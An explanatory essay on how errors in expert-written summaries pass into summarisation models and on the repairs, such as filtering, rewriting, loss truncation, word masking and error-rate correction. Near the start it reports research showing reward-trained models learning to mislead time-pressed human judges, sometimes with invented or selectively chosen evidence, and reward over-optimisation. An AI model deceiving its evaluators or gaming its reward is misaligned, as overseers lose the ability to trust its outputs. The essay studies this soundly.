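When summary A scores one point higher than another summary, people choose A about 73 percent of the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model for high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Readers preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users' summaries.

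Learning from judgements can therefore take a model beyond its writers, though these writers were not experts. It also replaces their errors with the judges'. A taste that the judges share does more damage here than a shared writing habit does in imitation. A perfect imitator repeats an error at the rate at which experts made it, while a model trained for reward can raise the rate. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a summary y is proportional to

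old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose judges who don't check the source like a certain confident but unsupported statement enough to add one point to the reward, and β is 0.5. The odds of including the statement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If 30 percent of the model's summaries contained it before, 76 percent will contain it afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained too hard against the reward model. The predicted scores kept rising while people's actual opinion of the summaries fell.

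Judges can also become worse at spotting mistakes as the model gets better at pleasing them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model won more approval without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Some wrong answers included invented or selectively chosen evidence. Judges with more time would have caught more of them, but a doctor checking a summary between patients may have only three minutes.

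### Rubrics written by experts

A judge with a list of criteria depends less on a general impression. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. Suppose an answer can earn 10 points for sending the patient to hospital and 5 for asking about medicines, and loses 8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but doesn't ask about medicines and suggests the unsafe dose scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13 percent.

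A rubric can penalize omissions, which neither a reference summary nor a quick comparison does well, but only omissions that its author thought of. If physicians habitually forget to ask whether a patient can pay for a drug, they may also forget to write a criterion for it, and a model that never asks will lose no marks for it. Physicians also sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, as Borgohain and Mariathas found.

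OpenAI also asked physicians to improve on models' answers. The physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models, so the models had caught up with them by the physicians' own criteria. Those criteria can't show whether the models also avoided the physicians' blind spots.

Developers have since used rubrics for training as well as testing. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model draft criteria with the help of reference answers, then trained another model to meet them. An omission in the reference answer could pass into the rubric, and from there into the trained model's answers. This is only a suspicion, but training would not reward the model for including a fact that the rubric left out.

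### Summaries of summaries

Some sources are too long for a judge to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise each section of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. They trained the model on people's demonstrations and judgements of single steps, so a judge had to read only the few pages that went into one step.

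Each level of summarizing loses something. If every level keeps 90 percent of what matters, four levels keep 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A judge who checks one level at a time would find a good summary at each and miss that a third of the important material was gone.

In practice, the losses are uneven. A central event comes up in many sections, so it will probably survive, while a clue that appears once can disappear at the first level because nothing yet shows that it matters. When people who had read the books rated the final summaries, only about 5 percent matched the average quality of a human-written one. Many read like a list of events without the connections between them. Such a summary can contain most of the important facts and still fail to explain the story, and counting what each level keeps would not reveal that failure.

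Invented details also affect later summaries differently from lost ones. If the model confuses two brothers while summarising chapter 3, that summary becomes the source for the next level, and a judge who compares the two texts will find the same mistake in both. The final summary can therefore be wrong about the book even if every later step is faithful to its input.

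## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Developers who know their expert-written summaries are faulty can drop or rewrite the worst ones, change the training so that the model learns less from them, or collect better summaries. Several of these repairs make a model more faithful, but some that help with news do almost nothing for hospital notes.

### Dropping bad pairs

*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to check whether the names in each target summary appear in the article. A partial match is enough, so "Obama" in the article supports "Barack Obama" in the summary. If a name is missing, the program deletes the sentence that contains it, or drops the pair if the summary has no other sentence. This removed 34 percent of the pairs in XSum, where every target is a single sentence, but only 0.1 percent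 in CNN/DailyMail.

Nan and colleagues fine-tuned BART once on the original XSum and once on a filtered version. Filtering raised the share of names in the summaries that also appeared in the article from 93.6 to 98.2 percent, which cut the share of unsupported names by nearly three quarters. ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. In one case, the original model wrongly added the UK to a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands. The model trained on filtered data named no country, so it lost the two correct countries along with the wrong one.

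The result makes the filter look better than it is, because the same name-matching program cleaned the data and scored the output. The filter also doesn't check dates and numbers, which people write in too many ways to match reliably, and it can't detect a sentence that combines real names incorrectly.

Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, used three programs to score how well each article supports its summary, and dropped every pair that scored in the lowest quarter on any of them. This left 58 percent of XSum and 54 percent of CNN/DailyMail. Because the cutoff was based on rank, it removed nearly half of CNN/DailyMail even though the articles already supported most of its summaries.

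They also trained a model on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set, to separate the benefit of better targets from the harm of having fewer. On XSum, ROUGE-2 was 21.8 with all the data, 20.3 with the random selection and 21.5 with the filtered set. On one measure of factual support, the scores were 0.420, 0.413 and 0.447, in the same order. The gain is modest, nobody read the summaries to confirm it, and the measure was one of the three used for filtering.

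Stricter filters lower ROUGE scores further and make models leave out more names. When Choubey and colleagues kept only a quarter of XSum, ROUGE-1 fell from 45.7 to 41.7, and the share of names in the journalists' summaries that the model also included fell from 54 to 43 percent. Some of that drop is harmless, since many of those names weren't in the article. In an appendix to *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung kept the training set the same size and varied only the proportion of suspect pairs. When that proportion was higher, the model produced fewer true details, according to an automatic classifier, but its ROUGE score went up. Developers who used ROUGE to decide how much to filter would therefore filter too little.

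Choubey and colleagues proposed a way to keep all the data. They train a base model on everything, then train one copy further on the cleanest pairs and another on the worst. They combine the three models' adjustable numbers:

new model = base + α × (clean copy − noisy copy)

A larger α moves the model further from the unwanted behavior. With a moderate α, the share of XSum summaries in which an automatic checker found no error rose from 34.8 to 40.6 percent, and ROUGE-1 barely changed. With α at 1, the share reached 48.8 percent, but ROUGE-1 fell by about 2 points. People who compared 100 pairs of summaries found the moderate version more accurate than the base model in 19 percent of them and less accurate in 14 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

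### Why filtering fails on small collections

Filtering suits large news collections because they have enough pairs to lose some and their summaries are short. A long summary is much more likely to contain an unsupported sentence. The hospital summaries used in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) averaged 23.5 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 90 percent chance of being supported, only about 8 percent of summaries that long would be free of unsupported sentences.

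The real sentences did much worse, and only 41 percent passed the researchers' test. Fewer than 2,000 of about 45,000 summaries had no unsupported medical terms. Even a filter that allowed up to a tenth of a summary's terms to be unsupported kept only about 6,000 summaries.

Removing pairs is a greater problem for small collections, which have few to begin with. *mFACE* (2022) applied an automatic check to BBC summaries in 45 languages, and the Scottish Gaelic set shrank from 1,313 pairs to 557. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) used abstracts of Cochrane medical reviews paired with expert-written summaries in simpler language. Dropping every pair whose summary contained an unsupported name, number or medical term left 245 of 3,568 pairs. Some of these summaries include a stock sentence giving the date up to which the evidence is current, which isn't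 in the abstract. Deleting only the sentences with unsupported details kept 3,479 pairs.

### Rewriting unsupported sentences

Adams and colleagues rewrote the unsupported sentences in their hospital summaries. To find them, they used a program that matched each summary sentence with a few sentences from the patient's notes. The program counted a sentence as supported if all its medical terms appeared in the notes and its meaning was close enough to the matched passage.

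No existing dataset paired unsupported sentences with corrected versions, so the researchers made one by having a model corrupt supported sentences, swapping medical terms and replacing stretches of text. They trained a second model to recover the original sentence from the corrupted one and the matched notes. This model wrote ten versions of each unsupported sentence in the real summaries, copying from the notes to varying degrees. A program chose the best-supported version, and the researchers trained a summarising model on the revised summaries.

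| Training summaries | Unsupported medical terms in the output | Doctor's supported terms included |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten, close to the notes' wording | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Rewriting reduced unsupported terms far more than filtering did, and the model also covered more of what the doctor had included. Copying sentences from the notes did nearly as well on these measures, but the summaries contained note headings and long lists of readings.

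An experienced clinician rated summaries for ten patients from 1 to 5. Consistency with the notes was 1.5 for the model trained on the original summaries, 3.2 after filtering and 3.5 after freer rewriting. Rewriting's lead over filtering was much smaller in these ratings than in the automatic scores. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7, probably because the method rewrites each sentence separately. These ratings are only a rough guide because they come from one clinician and ten patients.

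The paper's own example shows how rewriting can add an error. A doctor had written, probably correctly, that a patient received two cough medicines that the notes don't mention. The rewritten sentence says that she had a cough and was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support through a mask, when she arrived on the ward. But according to the notes, staff had taken her off BiPAP before an earlier transfer, and she then spent the night without it, so the new sentence is probably false. It still passes a check for medical terms because "BiPAP" and "cough" both appear in the notes.

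A person would be more likely to notice this, but annotating 45,000 summaries at the pace of Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators would take at least 9,000 hours.

### Ignoring improbable examples

Loss truncation requires no checker because it relies on the model's own loss, which is high for targets to which the model assigns low probability. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 news headlines and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the text the model received. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

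Loss truncation first trains a model on every example, because early losses mean little. It then tracks recent losses and skips examples whose loss is above a cut-off, such as the top 60 percent. To generate a headline, the model writes many candidates and picks one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from loss truncation scored 3.79, the journalists' headlines 3.63 and those from an ordinary model with beam search 3.51.

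Truncation and candidate selection together produced the result and greatly reduced the variety of the headlines. Truncation also discards good examples, because a correct headline about an unusual event is improbable too. Kang and Hashimoto skipped 60 percent of the headlines although only about 35 percent needed new facts, so they must have skipped at least 38 percent of the sound ones.

According to Flores and Cohan, the method fails when unsupported targets don't have clearly higher losses than the rest. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for targets with unsupported details and 0.043 for the others. Most words in a summary are ordinary, and their losses hide the difference in the few that matter. Flores and Cohan therefore counted only the loss on names, numbers, dates and medical terms when deciding which examples to skip.

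On the Cochrane summaries, 69.3 percent of outputs contained an unsupported detail after ordinary training. Loss truncation reduced this to 42.7 percent, and the finer version reduced it to 20.6 percent. But the finer version also cut ROUGE from 44.7 to 21.8, so its summaries shared much less wording with the experts'. On XSum, it barely helped, reducing the share of affected outputs from 76.9 to 75.5 percent. Unsupported details in XSum had a lower average loss than supported ones, probably because Flores and Cohan started from a model already trained on XSum, which had learned the dataset's patterns.

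Adams and colleagues had similar trouble with hospital notes, where loss truncation only reduced unsupported terms from 36.8 to 36.3 percent. They suggest the model couldn't unlearn what it had learned before truncation began. Systematic errors are also hard to catch with loss truncation because a model learns to predict them, which lowers their loss.

Loss truncation may even encourage omissions. A summary's loss is the sum of its words' losses. If the average is 2 per word, a 10-word summary has a loss of 20 and a 20-word one has a loss of 40. A cut-off of 30 would keep the short summary and skip the long one, even if both are correct and the long one includes a condition the reader needs.

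### Masking the faulty words

A developer can keep an example and ignore only its bad words. Goyal and Durrett trained a detector on 2,000 summaries in which people had highlighted unsupported words. They ran it on XSum's targets and changed the training objective to

Σᵢ Mᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th word of the target and x is the article. Mᵢ is 0 if the detector flags the word and 1 if it doesn't, so flagged words add nothing to the training objective.

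Masking reduced the share of output sentences with an error from 74.0 to 61.4 percent, while loss truncation reduced it to 70.9 percent. The same detector scored these sentences, but human judges ranked the three models in the same order. On average, they called 37.4 percent of the ordinary model's summaries factual, compared with 39.1 percent for loss truncation and 46.5 percent for masking.

About 38 percent of the words the detector flagged were supported, so masking also discards correct content. It leaves the surrounding words in place, so the model still learns phrases like "has been awarded" that need a sum after them. In Adams and colleagues' hospital summaries, masking unsupported terms reduced their share of the output's medical terms only from 36.8 to 33.8 percent.

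Cao and colleagues added a "reject" option to the model's vocabulary. During training, the model can choose this option when the next word looks unpredictable. When writing, it avoids sentences where rejection is likely. In a test on summaries by another model, it rejected 77.6 percent of the false details. It also rejected 13 percent of the details that the article supported and 25 percent of those that were true but not in the article. A stricter setting reduced rejections across both kinds of true details from about 15 to 6.8 percent, but it caught only 68.7 percent of the false ones.

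### Correcting for known error rates

Labels allow a more exact repair, because developers can list how often each true state leads to each recorded label. Suppose radiology reports omit a certain finding 30 percent of the time and never invent it. The error rates form a small matrix:

| True state | Label says present | Label says absent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 70% | 30% |
| Finding absent | 0% | 100% |

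If the labels show the finding in 14 percent of patients, the true rate is 0.14 / 0.70, or 20 percent. If reports also invent the finding in some healthy patients, the formula becomes

true rate = (recorded rate − invention rate) / (1 − omission rate − invention rate)

The same matrix can correct a model during training. The model estimates the probability p that the finding is present, and the matrix converts p into the probability that the label records the finding, here 0.7p. Training compares 0.7p with the recorded label, and doctors later see p. Without the correction, the model would give 42 percent to an image with a 60 percent chance of showing the finding, and with a 50 percent cut-off it would classify the image as normal.

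The correction assumes that every case of the finding is equally likely to be omitted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the finding. In 100 of them it is obvious and radiologists always report it, while in the other 100 it is subtle and they report it 40 percent of the time. The labels still show 140 cases, so the corrected overall estimate of 20 percent is right.

The estimates for individual images are wrong, though. Suppose 125 images show a faint shadow, including all 100 subtle cases. The labels mark 40 of them, or 32 percent, and the correction raises this to 46 percent, so the model calls the finding absent in these images, although 80 percent of them have it. For the obvious cases, the correction gives an impossible 143 percent. At a hospital where 150 of the 200 cases are subtle, the overall estimate is also too low, since the labels show only 110 cases and the correction raises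 the rate to just 15.7 percent.

Separate matrices for obvious and subtle findings would help, but someone would have to look at images again to estimate them. Small errors in the estimated rates can also change the result a lot. For enlarged hearts in Olatunji and colleagues' chest X-rays, the omission rate was about 89 percent and the invention rate 2.7 percent, and with these rates the formula recovers the true rate of 12 percent. If a developer had estimated the invention rate at 2.0 percent, the formula would have given 19 percent.

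### Collecting better summaries

People who write summaries for training should see only what the model will see. Zhang and colleagues' freelancers worked from the articles, and nearly all their summaries were faithful. At their rate of $4 per summary, replacing all of XSum's summaries would cost about $900,000. Doctors would cost far more. They would also have to write the training summaries separately from the reports that hospitals use, because hiding a patient's history from a radiologist would make care worse.

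Writers can also note which passage supports each statement. Adams and colleagues had to estimate these links afterwards with a program, but the writer already knows them. A statement with no supporting passage probably relies on information outside the source. A reviewer can check the other statements against their passages without rereading the whole source.

If developers record who wrote each summary and for whom, they can separate discharge notes for doctors from instructions for patients, or train the model to treat them differently. Harris and colleagues' model wrote more even-handed articles when each training prompt named the article's slant. But such tags can't make up for bad summaries. When Adams and colleagues tagged each hospital summary with how well the notes supported it, the share of unsupported terms fell only from 36.8 to 36.5 percent.

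Second opinions are most useful where errors are common. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of language models checked 500 machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The author found errors in 190 of them. The panel caught 97.4 percent of these, but only 64.5 percent of its flags were right, so it must have flagged about 287 translations. A person who reviewed those would find about 185 errors, compared with about 109 in a random selection of the same size. (The set contained more errors than usual by design.)

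### Language models as checkers

Recent studies show that language models can find mistakes in human labels. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers reviewed errors that a model had suggested in 500 summaries earlier annotators had marked as consistent with the source, and confirmed errors in 128 of them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what texts reveal about their speakers. Their labels were usually right, but they often missed about half of the cases. A language model found some of these. The texts were chosen because of disagreements, so the annotators probably did better overall.

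*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examines two collections of sentences translated into formal logic, where about 42 percent of the labels were wrong. With a language model's help, an annotator reached 90 percent accuracy after reviewing 20 percent of one collection and 5 percent of the other. If 90 percent is the share of labels that were correct overall, the model must have made most of the corrections in the second collection, because a person who checks 5 percent of the labels can fix at most 5 percent.

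Other tests went badly. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had copied from published studies. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random pieces of text. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a study's aim and all 40 entries in swapped rows and columns. For many of the wrong entries, it cited a page number as evidence that they were correct.

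The direct evidence on expert-written summaries comes from older tests, in which GPT-4 did poorly. It missed most of the unsupported statements in Hegselmann and colleagues' patient summaries, and Flores and Cohan report that it missed the unsupported dates in Cochrane's summaries. Newer models would probably do better, but developers should test this by planting known errors in their own data.

Human annotators are also an imperfect standard. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and their markings matched with an F1 score of only 0.20 on a strict measure. GPT-4o scored 0.09 against one of them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading the cases where a model and the reference disagree, because either may be wrong. Letting a model change the reference whenever it disagrees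 would be risky, since about 102 of the 310 sound translations in the Pali test would have been open to an unnecessary change.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A checker looks for additions by searching the source for support for each summary sentence, but to look for omissions it has to go through the source and decide what the reader needed. In Adams and colleagues' hospital collection, the notes for one stay average 703 sentences and the summary averages 23.5.

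Suppose a checker catches 90 percent of real problems and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. About 14 of the summary's sentences are unsupported, so the checker makes about 12 or 13 correct flags and hardly any false ones. Now suppose the summary omits important information from 10 sentences in the notes. The checker finds 9 of them but also flags about 35 of the other 693, so only one flag in five is right, and a reviewer would soon stop reading the flags.

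With a checklist like the one in *CareTransition-Audit*, the checker answers a few dozen questions instead of judging 703 sentences.

Filtering, truncation and masking can't add a missing fact to a target. Rewriting could, but Adams and colleagues rewrote only sentences with unsupported content, so a fully supported summary that omitted a dangerous allergy would have stayed unchanged.

### Matching the repair to the fault

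| Fault | Suitable repair | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements in a large collection of short summaries | Drop the pairs | Less varied training data |
| Unsupported statements throughout a small collection | Delete or rewrite the sentences | Rewriting can add errors and harm coherence |
| Hidden context that the model could also have | Supply it, as with earlier X-rays | The model needs it in use as well |
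| Labels with a known, steady error rate | Correct with a matrix | Someone has to recheck a sample |
| Labellers' random errors | Collect more labels and take a vote | Several experts per case |
| Important omissions | Write new summaries from a checklist | Expert time |
| A bias that all the experts share | Train on a measured outcome | Outcomes can mislead too |

Developers who need several repairs should supply missing sources first, so that a filter doesn't delete true statements those sources would have supported. They should also make the repairs before training a model on the faulty summaries, because Adams and colleagues' hospital experiment suggests that cleaning the summaries later may not undo what the model has learned.
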